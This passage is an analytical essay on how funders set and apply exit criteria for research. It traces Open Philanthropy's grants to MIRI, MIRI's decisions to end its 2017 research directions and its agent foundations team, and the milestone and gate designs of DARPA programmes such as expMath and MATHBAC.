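If the review had gone well, Open Philanthropy would have recommended about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years. That would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers and closed much of MIRI's funding gap. It decided against this mainly because of its doubts about agent foundations. It thought any figure from nothing to $1.5 million was defensible, and chose the one that would best signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI, but not enough to meet its needs in full. The sum was close to what it expected to give strong academic researchers in the field.

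Open Philanthropy's best argument for giving MIRI anything was that its own assessment might be wrong. MIRI had worked on the risks of advanced AI for many years while few others did, so hardly anyone was clearly qualified to judge the results. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, was also the most favourable, and Open Philanthropy thought he might understand the problem better. If the sceptics were wrong, the loss from withholding money could be large, because conventional funders were unlikely to step in.

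Doubt about one's own judgement is a good reason to pay for a year or two, but a weaker reason to pay indefinitely. It justifies a grant if the grant, or the time it allows, is likely to reduce the doubt. Otherwise the argument is just as strong in the tenth year as in the first. Open Philanthropy did expect to learn more. It thought most of its staff's important questions would be easier to answer over a longer period, and it planned to look again in two years.

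Much of the remaining case for supporting MIRI had little to do with theorems. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with writing publicly and in depth since 2001 about how to give AI systems the right values, when very few others were paying attention. MIRI had also helped to start two organisations that Open Philanthropy now funded. Supporting it might draw more technical people into the field and preserve a way of thinking that other groups lacked, one unusually pessimistic about standard methods. Part of the money also compensated MIRI's senior staff for the time they spent on the review. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for its early work.

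General support suits a grantee whose past benefits were, as Open Philanthropy put it, hard to predict. Its drawback is that the funder was paying for several things at once and could be disappointed with one of them without having to decide about the grant as a whole.

### The renewal conditions

Open Philanthropy announced a "strong chance" of renewal after one year and attached no research condition to it. The conditions applied to a more thorough reassessment that it was "likely" to carry out two years on, around September 2018. To renew at that point, it would "likely need to see" at least one of the following:

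- a "stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the relevance" of the agent foundations research
- "impressive results" from MIRI's newer research agenda on machine learning
- "new positive impact along some other dimension".

The items are joined by "and/or", so meeting any one of them would be enough. The funder's other warning, about renewals in two to three years, was stricter because it mentioned only the value of the research. Great success in recruiting young researchers would therefore have been enough under the list but not under that warning.

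Joining conditions with "or" can be reasonable. Suppose there are three conditions, each of which would pass 60% of sound research programmes and 30% of unsound ones, and that their results are independent. If a programme has to meet only one, 94% of sound programmes get through, and so do 66% of unsound ones. In the earlier example of a gate after a pilot, this rule is worth $7.8 million at a prior of 40%, compared with $5.2 million for a single condition. At a prior of 20%, it is worth slightly less than the single condition, $0.8 million compared with $0.9 million.

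That defence works only if all three conditions test the same thing, and Open Philanthropy's did not. "Some other dimension" could cover a popular book, a well-run summer school or a former employee's success elsewhere, none of which bears on whether agent foundations is worth funding. Open Philanthropy already believed that MIRI had a good chance of doing more unexpected good of this kind, so it had in effect predicted that the last condition would be met.

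The other two conditions were also vague, because Open Philanthropy did not define "stronger" or "impressive" or say who would decide. The advisers were the obvious judges, but Open Philanthropy did not commit to following their judgment, and it had just made a grant despite their doubts. Both the promise to reassess and the requirement itself included the word "likely", so Open Philanthropy could have skipped the reassessment, or renewed its support without MIRI meeting any of the three conditions, and still have kept its word. MIRI would have failed only if someone at Open Philanthropy had decided that it met none of the three in two years.

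### The 2017 renewal

Open Philanthropy renewed its support in October 2017, about 13 months after the first grant, with a far larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. It gave two main reasons for renewing and increasing the funding "sooner than expected."

One was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. The field generally regarded the reviewer as outstanding, as did at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was similarly excited about MIRI's work.

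On Soares's figures, praise from one such reviewer is stronger evidence than indifference. The new review also settled a question that Open Philanthropy had left open in 2016, when it wrote that it could not tell how good logical induction was until MIRI had written it up. But a funder who keeps asking reviewers will eventually find one who is enthusiastic. If each of twelve reviewers has an 8% chance of liking a piece of work that leads nowhere, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. This explanation is less likely here because few people have the standing that Open Philanthropy described, but it is hard to judge because Open Philanthropy did not say how many such people it had asked.

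The advisers remained unconvinced, and the balance of their opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. However, it wrote that there was now a "much more robust" case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how much it differed from other work on AI safety.

This standard is lower than the one of 2016. A small chance of a very large benefit can justify a grant. At a 2% chance of success, $3.75 million breaks even if success is worth about $190 million. But Open Philanthropy gave no figure for the chance or the benefit, and it is hard to think of a result that would have shown the chance to be trivial. If it had written "2%, and we will stop below 1%", it could at least have revised its estimate when the next set of papers arrived.

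The other reason was that Open Philanthropy had become less worried about appearing to endorse MIRI strongly. In 2016 it had made few other grants in the field, so a large one might have looked like a strong endorsement. It had since made several more. This limit on MIRI's funding therefore did not depend on MIRI's performance.

One condition from this period had a clear test. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the increase depended on MIRI's ability to raise the other half of its budget elsewhere. The $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend from 2018 to 2020, and Open Philanthropy was open to giving more if outside support also grew. It usually avoided providing more than half of an organisation's funding so that the grantee would not depend on a single funder. Anyone with MIRI's accounts could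 check this condition, but it measured only MIRI's appeal to donors. Other donors might also have been relying on Open Philanthropy's judgement, in which case their donations did not reflect an independent assessment of MIRI.

Two outsiders had meanwhile set a more definite test than the funder's. Gregory Lewis, the sceptical commenter on MIRI's 2016 fundraising post, bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds on whether Open Philanthropy's next review would evaluate MIRI's research more favourably than the last. The bet was tied to a named event, and one side was certain to lose. Lewis later conceded, and Shulman had the money sent to MIRI. However, the bet depended on the funder's opinion, which could improve while most of the advisers remained doubtful.

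The new grant also ran for three years, with the last payment due in 2019, so the reassessment planned for autumn 2018 would now fall in the middle of it. Open Philanthropy had already promised the money for that period, whatever a reassessment found.

### Setting the amount by committee

Open Philanthropy made its next decision in February 2019, by a new process. For several of its largest grantees in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, it had replaced the single programme officer with a small committee of staff and trusted outside advisers. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, the members read material that the organisations submitted, met to discuss it, and then each voted on how to divide a set budget among the grantees or save some of it for later. The average of the votes determined each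 grant.

Open Philanthropy said it found it hard to judge the right size for each grant, and harder still to understand each grantee well enough to oversee it sufficiently, given how much of their funding it supplied. It added that individual donors sometimes believed its investigations were deeper than they were. It said the committee would make decisions less idiosyncratic and give each organisation more people to answer to, while keeping to a "hits-based" philosophy, which accepts many failures for a few very large successes.

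A fixed budget imposes a discipline that the 2016 conditions lacked, because money given to MIRI is unavailable to other grantees. But averaging members' votes is a poor way to decide when to stop funding. If three of five members vote to give nothing and the other two vote for $4 million and $6 million, the grantee receives $2 million, whereas a majority vote would have ended the funding. Open Philanthropy deliberately chose averages over majority or consensus decisions to leave room for individual judgement, and averaging does let a minority who see something the others miss keep a project alive. It also means that sceptics can reduce a grant, which is useful, but cannot end the funding unless every member votes for zero.

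MIRI received $2,112,500 over two years in the committee's first round, according to MIRI (2019), and expected the same committee to set the size of any future grants. In November 2019 Open Philanthropy raised the amount to $2,652,500. It explained the award in a few lines, saying that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in earlier write-ups and that the committee's aggregated judgements had set the figure. It repeated this explanation almost word for word in its announcement of a $7,703,750 grant in 2020.

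| Grant | Amount | Open Philanthropy's yearly support | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | $0.5m | Detailed review, strong reservations, value beyond the research |
| 2017 | $3.75m for three years | $1.25m | One very positive review, less concern about signalling |
| 2019 | $2.65m for two years | About $2.3m in 2019, before the November increase | Earlier pros and cons, committee average |
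| 2020 | $7.70m for two years | About $4.4m in 2020 and 2021 | Earlier pros and cons, committee average |

The yearly figures for 2019 and 2020 include money from overlapping grants. The explanations became shorter as the sums grew. Dewey spent some 100 hours on the smallest grant, which also had twelve reviewers. For the largest, the funder's public case relied on a reference to earlier write-ups in which it had called itself sceptical. The committee may well have discussed MIRI's research in depth, but neither MIRI nor other donors could learn from the announcements what had persuaded it or what would have changed its mind.

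Open Philanthropy also exceeded its limit of half of MIRI's budget, the only condition that included a number. MIRI calculated that the 2020 grant, together with the rest of the 2019 one, would cover roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy had described the limit as its usual practice and not as a rule, so it broke no promise.

The four grants total $14,606,250. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was originally going to provide $1.46 million of the last one as part of a partnership with Open Philanthropy to fund work on long-term risks. Open Philanthropy later decided not to proceed with the partnership, and other funders paid his share. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI a separate $150,000 project grant to help programmers retrain for careers in AI safety. Including that grant, the total is within $2,000 of the $14,758,050 once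 shown in MIRI's *Top Contributors*. The April 2026 edition lists $15,925,143 and doesn't explain the increase.

### Met, waived or replaced?

The conditions concerned a renewal two years after the first grant, so the 2017 grant did not strictly have to satisfy them. They first applied to the decision in February 2019. By then MIRI had logical induction and the favourable review of it, which was real evidence of technical quality. But the condition was a stronger case for relevance, and Open Philanthropy was not reporting one when it said it saw the pros and cons "similarly" to before. None of the later announcements mentions impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or any new impact of another kind.

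Open Philanthropy also did not publish the promised reassessment with either of the grants that should have depended on it. In 2016, it had planned to ask whether the case for MIRI's research had improved. The committee instead asked how much of a budget MIRI should get, which it could answer without forming a shared view of agent foundations. Its vote therefore wasn't the planned reassessment, although it brought in more people and compared MIRI with other uses of the money.

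Open Philanthropy replaced the conditions with a lower standard in 2017 and then with a voting procedure in 2019. Nobody announced that the conditions no longer applied, so "waived" is not quite the right word. The reasons for each change were sensible: a strong reviewer had appeared, the funder had more grants than it could oversee closely, and several judges are often better than one. But a funder can act on such reasons and still lose track of the question it meant to revisit, particularly if no named person is responsible for asking it on a set date.

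The strongest point in Open Philanthropy's favour is that a strict funding condition in September 2016 would have stopped it from supporting MIRI in the same month that MIRI published its best result. The first grant, at $500,000, was a cheap way to wait and see, and Open Philanthropy learned from waiting. That argument applies to the first grant and much of the second, but is harder to extend to the $10.4 million that followed, for which Open Philanthropy cited no new information about the research.

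MIRI's alignment research stopped before its funding did. MIRI (2024) says it began to scale back the research in late 2020, within months of its largest grant, after its leaders had lost confidence in the work. Because the grant was general support, MIRI could keep the money. It ran no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025, partly because it received major gifts in 2020 and 2021 and partly because it had reduced its plans. Open Philanthropy discontinued the committee in February 2022 and handed its work to two of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking teams. Early in 2026, Dustin Moskovitz gave MIRI a further $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), but by then MIRI was campaigning for a halt to AI development.

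## How did MIRI itself decide to stop its research programmes?

MIRI's leaders ended two research programmes. In December 2020 they gave up on a group of software-based projects begun in 2017, and in June 2024 they parted ways with the agent foundations team. Open Philanthropy's general support helped pay for both programmes, but none of its published conditions required MIRI to stop either.

### What did MIRI start in 2017?

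MIRI (2017) announced that it would explore new research directions while continuing its work on agent foundations. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) outlined the new directions but withheld the technical details. They grew out of ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, another MIRI researcher, who had begun the earliest version about three years before.

Modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which reduces a network's errors through many small adjustments to its internal numbers. The method works even if nobody understands how the network reaches its answers. MIRI hoped to find a different foundation for optimisation that would apply just as broadly but let people see and direct what a system was aiming at. It also looked for kinds of thinking that a program could carry out transparently without the hand-written rules of early AI, and it planned experiments on deeper alignment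 problems than anyone had yet put into software. MIRI wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic.

The research aimed at what Soares called "deconfusion", which means being able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity, whereas a student today can learn the concepts that later mathematicians worked out. Soares valued logical induction more for reducing confusion in this way than for its particular algorithm.

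Deconfusion is hard for a funder to verify. Soares accepted that the evidence for it was mostly abstract argument, with weak support from working demonstrations, and he guessed that most outsiders would see the research as having no practical interest. He wrote that many at MIRI disagreed because they had long-term models for judging which short-term achievements would indicate progress. Soares did not publish those models, which a funder could have used to set milestones.

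The new work also seemed likely to grow faster. Agent foundations needed a rare kind of mathematician, while Soares believed excellent engineers from many backgrounds could speed up the new projects. MIRI set out to hire about ten research staff in two years and had hired eight by December 2019, with a ninth due to start. Its spending rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to about $6 million in 2019. In November 2018 Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

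### What could donors still check?

In the same update, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. One reason was that nobody can tell in advance whether a better understanding of alignment will also help people build more powerful AI. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that engineers know how large the rounding error can be. It makes no calculation faster, and a similar alignment result would be safe to publish. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, and publishing an alignment result like that might speed up the technology that MIRI feared.

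He also reported that some researchers flinched away from ideas because they had not yet worked out whether it would be safe to share them, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took time, and he doubted that outsiders gained much from it.

Soares acknowledged that the secrecy policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, get criticism from other scientists and raise money from donors, who could not see whether the work deserved support. He expected MIRI to face the last two problems in full. They had kept it from adopting the policy years earlier, and it could do so now partly because money had become less scarce. Open Philanthropy's second grant and a surge of cryptocurrency donations had both come in late 2017, so unrestricted money probably helped make the policy possible.

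Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought it useful for one organisation to try this, if only so that others could see the consequences. Soares expected the policy to speed up research on balance. Demski, in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, drew on his own time there to argue the opposite, that secret work slowed down considerably because it lacked the feedback that public work gets. Neither man had measurements to support his view. Demski was also never clear on what exactly would happen if MIRI did find something good enough.

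Donors also lost a specific measure of progress. In 2018, Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations research, had predicted how much progress MIRI would make that year in each of five areas. On his scale, 1 meant limited progress, 2 meant weak to modest progress, and 3 meant modest progress. MIRI later compared these predictions with his scores for its published work.

| Area | Predicted | Scored |
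|---|---|---|
| How an agent should make decisions | 3 | 2 |
| How it can model a world that contains it | 3 | 1 |
| How it can trust successors and helpers | 2 | 1 |
| How to stop its parts working against each other | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

The published work fell short of the forecast in three areas and beat it in none. MIRI cautioned that its researchers had kept more of their work private than Garrabrant expected, so the scores did not measure overall progress. This caveat was fair, but it meant a donor could not tell whether the research had been slow or just kept private. MIRI then stopped making these predictions, the closest thing it had to public milestones, because it could not say what it would disclose in 2019. Donors could still read the public papers and look at MIRI's staff numbers and spending, but for the largest programme they had only the leaders' own summaries.

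### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

In its summary for 2018, MIRI called progress on the new directions "steady and significant" but significantly slower than it would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software. In December 2019, Soares again reported "steady progress" and said he felt less confused each week than the week before (MIRI, 2019). For example, he and his colleagues might notice that order theory, the mathematics of rankings and similar relations, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. But he was disappointed by how much time he had spent repairing his own frameworks, and he had expected more exciting results by then. He now expected them "reasonably soon", but added that sizeable results in this kind of research can be years apart.

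He may well have been right on each point, but taken together, his points meant that almost nothing could count as evidence against the programme. If a funder had asked him to put a date on "reasonably soon" and describe one such result, MIRI would have had a milestone. Instead, MIRI planned to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021.

One year later, Soares wrote in MIRI (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He wrote this eight months after Open Philanthropy's largest grant. Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved to different experiments. MIRI said it would make its case to donors when its plans were more solid.

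The pandemic may have influenced the timing. Many of the researchers had moved into shared houses in fairly rural areas. MIRI said that while there, they put more effort into experiments that could settle a question and changed course more often. It said the biggest such change was moving away from the 2017 directions.

MIRI has not published the programme's cost. It spent about $17 million in total from 2018 to 2020 and called these directions its largest focus, but that figure also covers agent foundations, workshops and a new office. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, commented on MIRI (2025), a fundraising post, that the research push had been absolutely the right bet and had produced essentially nothing. He dated it to 2020 and 2021, but his description of an ambitious project involving many people fits the 2017 directions. Another commenter had asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and their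 costs. Sabien answered that MIRI wants donors who will pay for a range of unusual experiments without a full justification of each, and that people who want to buy a known product should give it less.

### Is slowness a good reason to stop?

Part of Soares's stated reason was that alignment researchers work under a deadline. He argued that if a project moves too slowly, they should drop it for one with a real chance of shaping the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Soares was comparing a project with other uses of the same people, rather than with its cost as the basic stopping rule does.

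An example with invented numbers shows when his argument works. Suppose an old project has a 30% chance of being sound and needs another 15 years, while a new one has a 10% chance and needs five. If the hazard rate for dangerous AI arriving is 15% per year, the old project has about a 3% chance of succeeding in time and the new one nearly 5%. At a hazard rate of 5%, the old project is better, by 14% to 8%. Their chances are equal at a rate of about 11%. A team can therefore be right to abandon the project it thinks is more likely to be sound, but only if it has a faster one to move to.

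In December 2020, MIRI had no faster alternative to the project. Its research leaders were pessimistic about most of the proposals they had seen from the rest of the field, and they were still searching for a plan of their own. They were therefore comparing the project with the search for a new one, which also takes years. They kept some work on the 2017 directions going. They searched through 2021 and 2022 without finding a technical plan that they wanted to back on the same scale, though they could not have known in advance that the search would turn out this way.

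MIRI judged that its research was progressing too slowly for the time it thought was left before AGI. Outsiders could check neither the progress nor the timeline, because they could not read the research and Soares gave no figure for how far off he thought AGI was.

He also could not tell whether the project had failed because MIRI had made mistakes in carrying it out, because the domain was inherently difficult, or because the underlying theory was flawed. For a funder, the difference matters. If MIRI had made mistakes, another team might succeed with the same idea. If the domain was too hard, the idea might need more time than anyone had, and if the theory was flawed, nobody should try it again. Many at MIRI, Soares included, still had some hope for the theory. Other researchers might have settled the question, as Sawin and Demski did when they published their disproof about logical probabilities,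 but MIRI had not released the work, so outsiders could learn very little from the project's failure.

### The end of the agent foundations team

Agent foundations research continued after the 2020 decision, though it was closely related to the new research directions. Soares had described those directions as approaching the same sort of problem from new angles. In its 2020 update, MIRI named two pieces of mathematics as its most interesting public work of the year. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames is a theory that derives the boundary between an agent and its surroundings instead of assuming it. In infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel model how an agent reasons when its hypotheses may not include the truth. The agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

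In 2023 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, gave two main reasons. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and some of its staff had found OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected. The public and policymakers had also taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. Bourgon thought policy work very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan he knew of looked worse.

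The shorter timelines only partly explain the change. In a poll that autumn, MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years until AGI, which is long enough for some theoretical projects. The leaders must also have thought that useful theory would take much longer than that. Soares and Yudkowsky went further and held that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human cognition first and leave the problem to smarter successors, and no theorem from the agent foundations team was likely to change their minds.

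Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the change of strategy, and Bourgon printed her dissent in a footnote to the announcement. She accepted a short-term push on policy but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She wanted more technical work that could support regulation, such as safety standards, including theoretical frameworks that drew on MIRI's experience with agent foundations. She thought scientific advisers and decision-makers at AI companies needed technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones. MIRI did adopt part of what she recommended. It built a technical governance team, which advises governments and studies how to verify an international agreement, but did not give the theorists a part in this work.

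In June 2024 MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and "sponsored" the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. Senior leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity handles the money and legal affairs of a project it does not run. Donors would then have funded the team alone, much as with a project grant, and the team could have continued without the leaders' belief in its work. MIRI did not explain why it rejected fiscal sponsorship.

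One commenter objected that a pause in AI development is useful only if people do something with the extra time, and asked why MIRI, if it wanted a pause, would not at least sponsor research on the problems somebody would then have to solve. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that MIRI still supported some alignment research and might support more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. He himself thought it was good on balance that the field existed.

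The objection has force because MIRI's leaders gave up on the team for lack of time while adopting a strategy meant to gain time. If a halt succeeded, slow mathematical research would become more valuable, and experienced researchers might be hard to bring back together. Bensinger's answer works only if the leaders doubted that the research would succeed even with many more years, or if someone else was better placed to host it. Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision, because they wanted this research to be ready for a period when AI could help with it. After talking to the team, the commenter came to accept the second reason, concluding that the researchers would be better off with their own budget and agenda than in an organisation that had lost hope in their work.

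### Where did the researchers go?

In August 2024, Abram Demski, one of the team's researchers, had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not found funding. MIRI's decision process, and then grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. He set up a Patreon account so that supporters could pay him monthly, and decided to continue his research roughly as before. His main question was when an agent that can modify itself will preserve properties such as safety, which he saw as a question about when one intelligence can trust another.

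Grants and donations later covered Demski's work for 2025 and 2026. In *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), he asked for money for 2027 and listed two papers. The first treats self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects are certain. The second drops that assumption and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. He called this an incremental improvement. He placed most of his hope in a theory by Sam Eisenstat, whose results MIRI had featured in 2018. Demski's review, *Condensation*, describes it as a theory of how a reasoner should choose latent variables, the unobserved quantities it uses to organise what it observes. He hopes it will help researchers define agency and alignment in a way that still applies when a system's concepts change. He wrote the update mainly because Manifund, which hosts his funding request, had prompted him to.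 Donors can learn more from it about his year than MIRI's donors ever learned about the 2017 directions.

MATS's page *Abram Demski* lists him as a research scientist at AFFINE, a small network that held its first month-long alignment seminar near Prague in spring 2026. *AFFINE* argues that funding and status reward quick output that is easy to assess, which pushes newcomers towards problems that are easy to state and away from the search for better foundations. Its organisers also expect AI to improve fastest at well-specified problems, which would leave people to find the right questions. They quote Demski, who felt that with the recent model Claude 4.8 he could "just keep going and keep making progress".

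The thirty participants found it hard to believe that nobody would judge them on output. According to one participant, the organisers stopped everyone halfway through to complain that they were producing too much. The organisers say they cannot measure whether they freed people to think, though they believe they did. AFFINE is tiny compared with MIRI. In mid-2026 it asked donors to pay its core team the minimum wage for two months while they prepared a second seminar for January. The wider field is small too. Iliad's *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* describes plans for a March conference of about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University, the third in its series.

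People who know the work well still disagree about its value. In the comments on *What just happened?*, a retrospective on AI alignment, an early contributor to agent foundations saw little connection between the field and the AI systems now being developed, and described it as "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. Another commenter replied to similar doubts that simple and powerful theories, such as Newton's and Darwin's, seem impossible until someone finds them. The discussion also includes the argument that MIRI's plan at least "failed gracefully", because it began by trying to understand agents and did not pour money and computing power into systems that nobody understood. If so, the failure wasted money and time but did little other damage.

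### What did unrestricted money allow?

MIRI's recent fundraising provides little evidence about the value of its theory, because the organisation's purpose had changed. Its December 2025 fundraiser brought in $1.8 million from donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Together with $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, this roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. MIRI (2025) had asked for money to warn the public about superintelligence and to help governments stop its development. Its 2026 budget included about $2.3 million for "research", a heading that covered most of its governance work. It still supported a small amount of technical alignment research. Duleba (2026), who managed MIRI's communications team before leaving to do alignment research, writes in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* that MIRI never stopped such work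 but made it a much smaller part of what it does.

Because MIRI had general support, Soares could write in 2020 that the work had largely failed without risking the money already promised for 2021. If Open Philanthropy had funded the 2017 directions with a project grant, MIRI would probably have had to renegotiate the terms or return some of the money when it abandoned them. If the next payment had depended on his report, Soares would have had a reason to repeat the more hopeful message of 2019.

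The same freedom let MIRI's leaders decide when to end each programme. They gave up on the 2017 directions after about three years, which is quick for research this speculative. Only a year earlier, Soares had expected exciting results reasonably soon. They kept the agent foundations team for another three and a half years while its two sponsors lost hope in it. A funder who wanted to end that work in 2021 would have had to withdraw from MIRI altogether, and one who wanted to save it in 2024 would have had to pay the researchers directly, as Demski's supporters later did.

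## How does a DARPA programme manager decide what to continue?

DARPA keeps far more control over research than a funder that gives general support. Its programme managers pick several teams for each programme and decide at fixed points which to keep funding. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) calls this the "ARPA model" and contrasts it with the usual practice of public funders, which leave scientists to manage their own projects.

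### How a programme begins

Managers come from universities, companies or other parts of government and leave after three to five years. They choose their own topic, though an office director and the head of DARPA must approve it. They ask the military what it needs and bring scientists together to suggest ways of meeting those needs. Much of the detailed evidence on how this works comes from ARPA-E, which the US Department of Energy has run on DARPA's model since 2009. A manager there may spend up to 18 months of a three-year term designing one programme, which might then give ten teams $3 million each.

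Managers also have wide freedom in choosing teams. DARPA's managers don't need outside peer review. ARPA-E does collect reviews, but the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) found that about half of its projects would not have been funded if it had chosen only the highest-scoring proposals. Among proposals with the same average score, its managers were more likely to pick those on which reviewers disagreed. MIRI's research drew mostly lukewarm reviews and one very enthusiastic one, which is the kind of disagreement ARPA-E's managers favoured.

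Paying several teams to pursue the same goal helps a manager interpret failure. Soares had only MIRI's own attempt to go on, and could not tell why its 2017 research directions had failed. Suppose a competent team with a sound idea misses its first target 40% of the time. If the manager funds one such team and it misses, the manager learns little. If the manager funds five and their luck is independent, all five would miss only about 1% of the time, so if they all do, the fault probably lies in the goal or the timetable. However, five teams cost five times as much as one, and a field as small as agent foundations may not have that many.

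### The Heilmeier questions

DARPA assesses every proposed programme with eight questions written by George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977. The table paraphrases them from DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* and adds the reason each answer implies for stopping a programme.

| Question | Implied reason to stop |
|---|---|
| 1. What are you trying to do, in plain words? | None, but no test is possible without an answer |
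| 2. How do people do it today, and what limits them? | Someone else removes the limit first |
| 3. What is new here, and why should it work? | The reason for expecting success proves false |
| 4. Who cares, and what would success change? | The need disappears |
| 5. What are the risks? | One of the risks comes true |
| 6. What will it cost? | The money runs out |
| 7. How long will it take? | The time runs out |
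| 8. What are the mid-term and final exams? | The team fails an exam |

The eighth answer is effectively a result-based exit criterion. The second, third and fourth answers can supply premise-based criteria because they depend on assumptions about the world outside the project.

An answer can go out of date quickly. DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025) called for an AI collaborator that would speed up mathematics by orders of magnitude. In March 2025, DARPA answered the second question by saying that existing work on AI for mathematics aimed at school olympiad problems, not professional research, and neglected the search for useful abstractions. DARPA told applicants to budget for a start in January 2026, and by that August OpenAI's models were solving open research problems. The programme may still be worthwhile, since DARPA wants a tool that mathematicians can work with,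 but at least half of the original answer no longer holds.

DARPA's tests for expMath are unusually concrete. Testers remove a lemma (an intermediate result on the way to a theorem) from a research paper or textbook, then ask the AI system to supply it, prove it in a formal language and explain the proof in ordinary words. The target is to succeed on 90% of the test problems, 100 times faster than a graduate student working by hand. A second set of teams designs the tests and runs them every six months. Yet the programme has a single 36-month period with no phases, so DARPA does not always schedule a decision on whether to continue.

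The Heilmeier questions, which a manager answers to win approval for a programme, become exit criteria only if someone also records what would make each answer false and checks for it on a set date.

### A mathematical programme with phases

DARPA's *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC)* (2026) describes a programme with a gate. The programme concerns how AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, should share information when they work together on scientific problems. DARPA considers current methods trial and error and wants to replace them with a mathematical theory. It planned to start a 16-month first phase in September 2026, worth at most $2 million per award, followed by an 18-month second phase.

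Some teams study which agents should communicate and when, while others look for general principles in scientific data. The first group's main milestones and deliverables are as follows.

| Month | What the team must deliver |
|---|---|
| 1 | Its choice of mathematics, and a measurement of how well its present methods work |
| 3 | A report on first successes or failures, and a first description of the theory |
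| 6 | A thorough description of the theory, and a demonstration with independent testers |
| 9 | First software, with simplified models that predict what chosen agents will output |
| 12 | The theory itself |
| 13 | A side-by-side comparison with the baseline |
| 14 | A working design tool |
| 16 | A final report and a catalogue of the best ways for agents to communicate |

DARPA pays for each milestone on completion. A team whose theory was failing could still collect the early payments, because its milestone reports can describe failures. These milestones mainly keep the work on schedule and the manager informed. The most important decision comes at the end of the first phase, when DARPA will weigh each team's performance, its proposal for the next phase and the money available. DARPA may invite only one team to continue, so a team could meet every milestone and still lose its funding.

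The announcement sets no numerical pass mark for that decision. Independent testers write the scoring rules by month 4 and a set of problems for each team by month 7. From then on, the testers compare each team with the best AI system for scientific discovery available at the time, which DARPA calls a "living metric". This avoids the problem that expMath ran into, because no team can succeed by beating an obsolete system. But the teams cannot know at the start how well they will have to perform.

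The test for teams that look for principles is cleverer. Their agents must first rediscover a known scientific law using only literature from before its discovery. Then, in months 5 to 7, they must find a new one. DARPA's example of an ambitious goal is to rediscover the periodic table and then find an equivalent for molecules. However, an "unknown surprising correlation" would also meet the target, and anyone who searches a large enough dataset will find some.

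To guard against such shallow successes, DARPA says it does not want teams "chasing" metrics, and it requires a mathematical explanation of why each method worked or failed. The testers and DARPA then assess that explanation. A team that showed why an idea cannot work, much as Sawin and Demski did, would therefore have something to deliver, but DARPA would still decide whether the team entered the second phase.

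Among DARPA's recent mathematical programmes, the one described in *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024) is the closest to alignment. It has two 18-month phases and tests the hypothesis that mathematics, with better measurement, can guarantee what an AI system is able to do. Mathematicians develop the theory, and separate teams test it on a large scale. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announces a $3.7 million contract for this kind of testing. For individual problems, the theory must predict an AI model's scores on tests it has not yet taken to within 5% of the actual result.

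That target addresses a weakness of milestones such as "prove X by June", which a theorist can often meet with a bound too loose to use. Such a bound would not predict a score to within 5%. But a good statistical forecast could meet the target without any theory behind it. MATHBAC's requirement for an explanation would exclude such a forecast. A funder who wants theory that is both deep and useful probably needs both requirements.

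### HACMS: proofs against hackers

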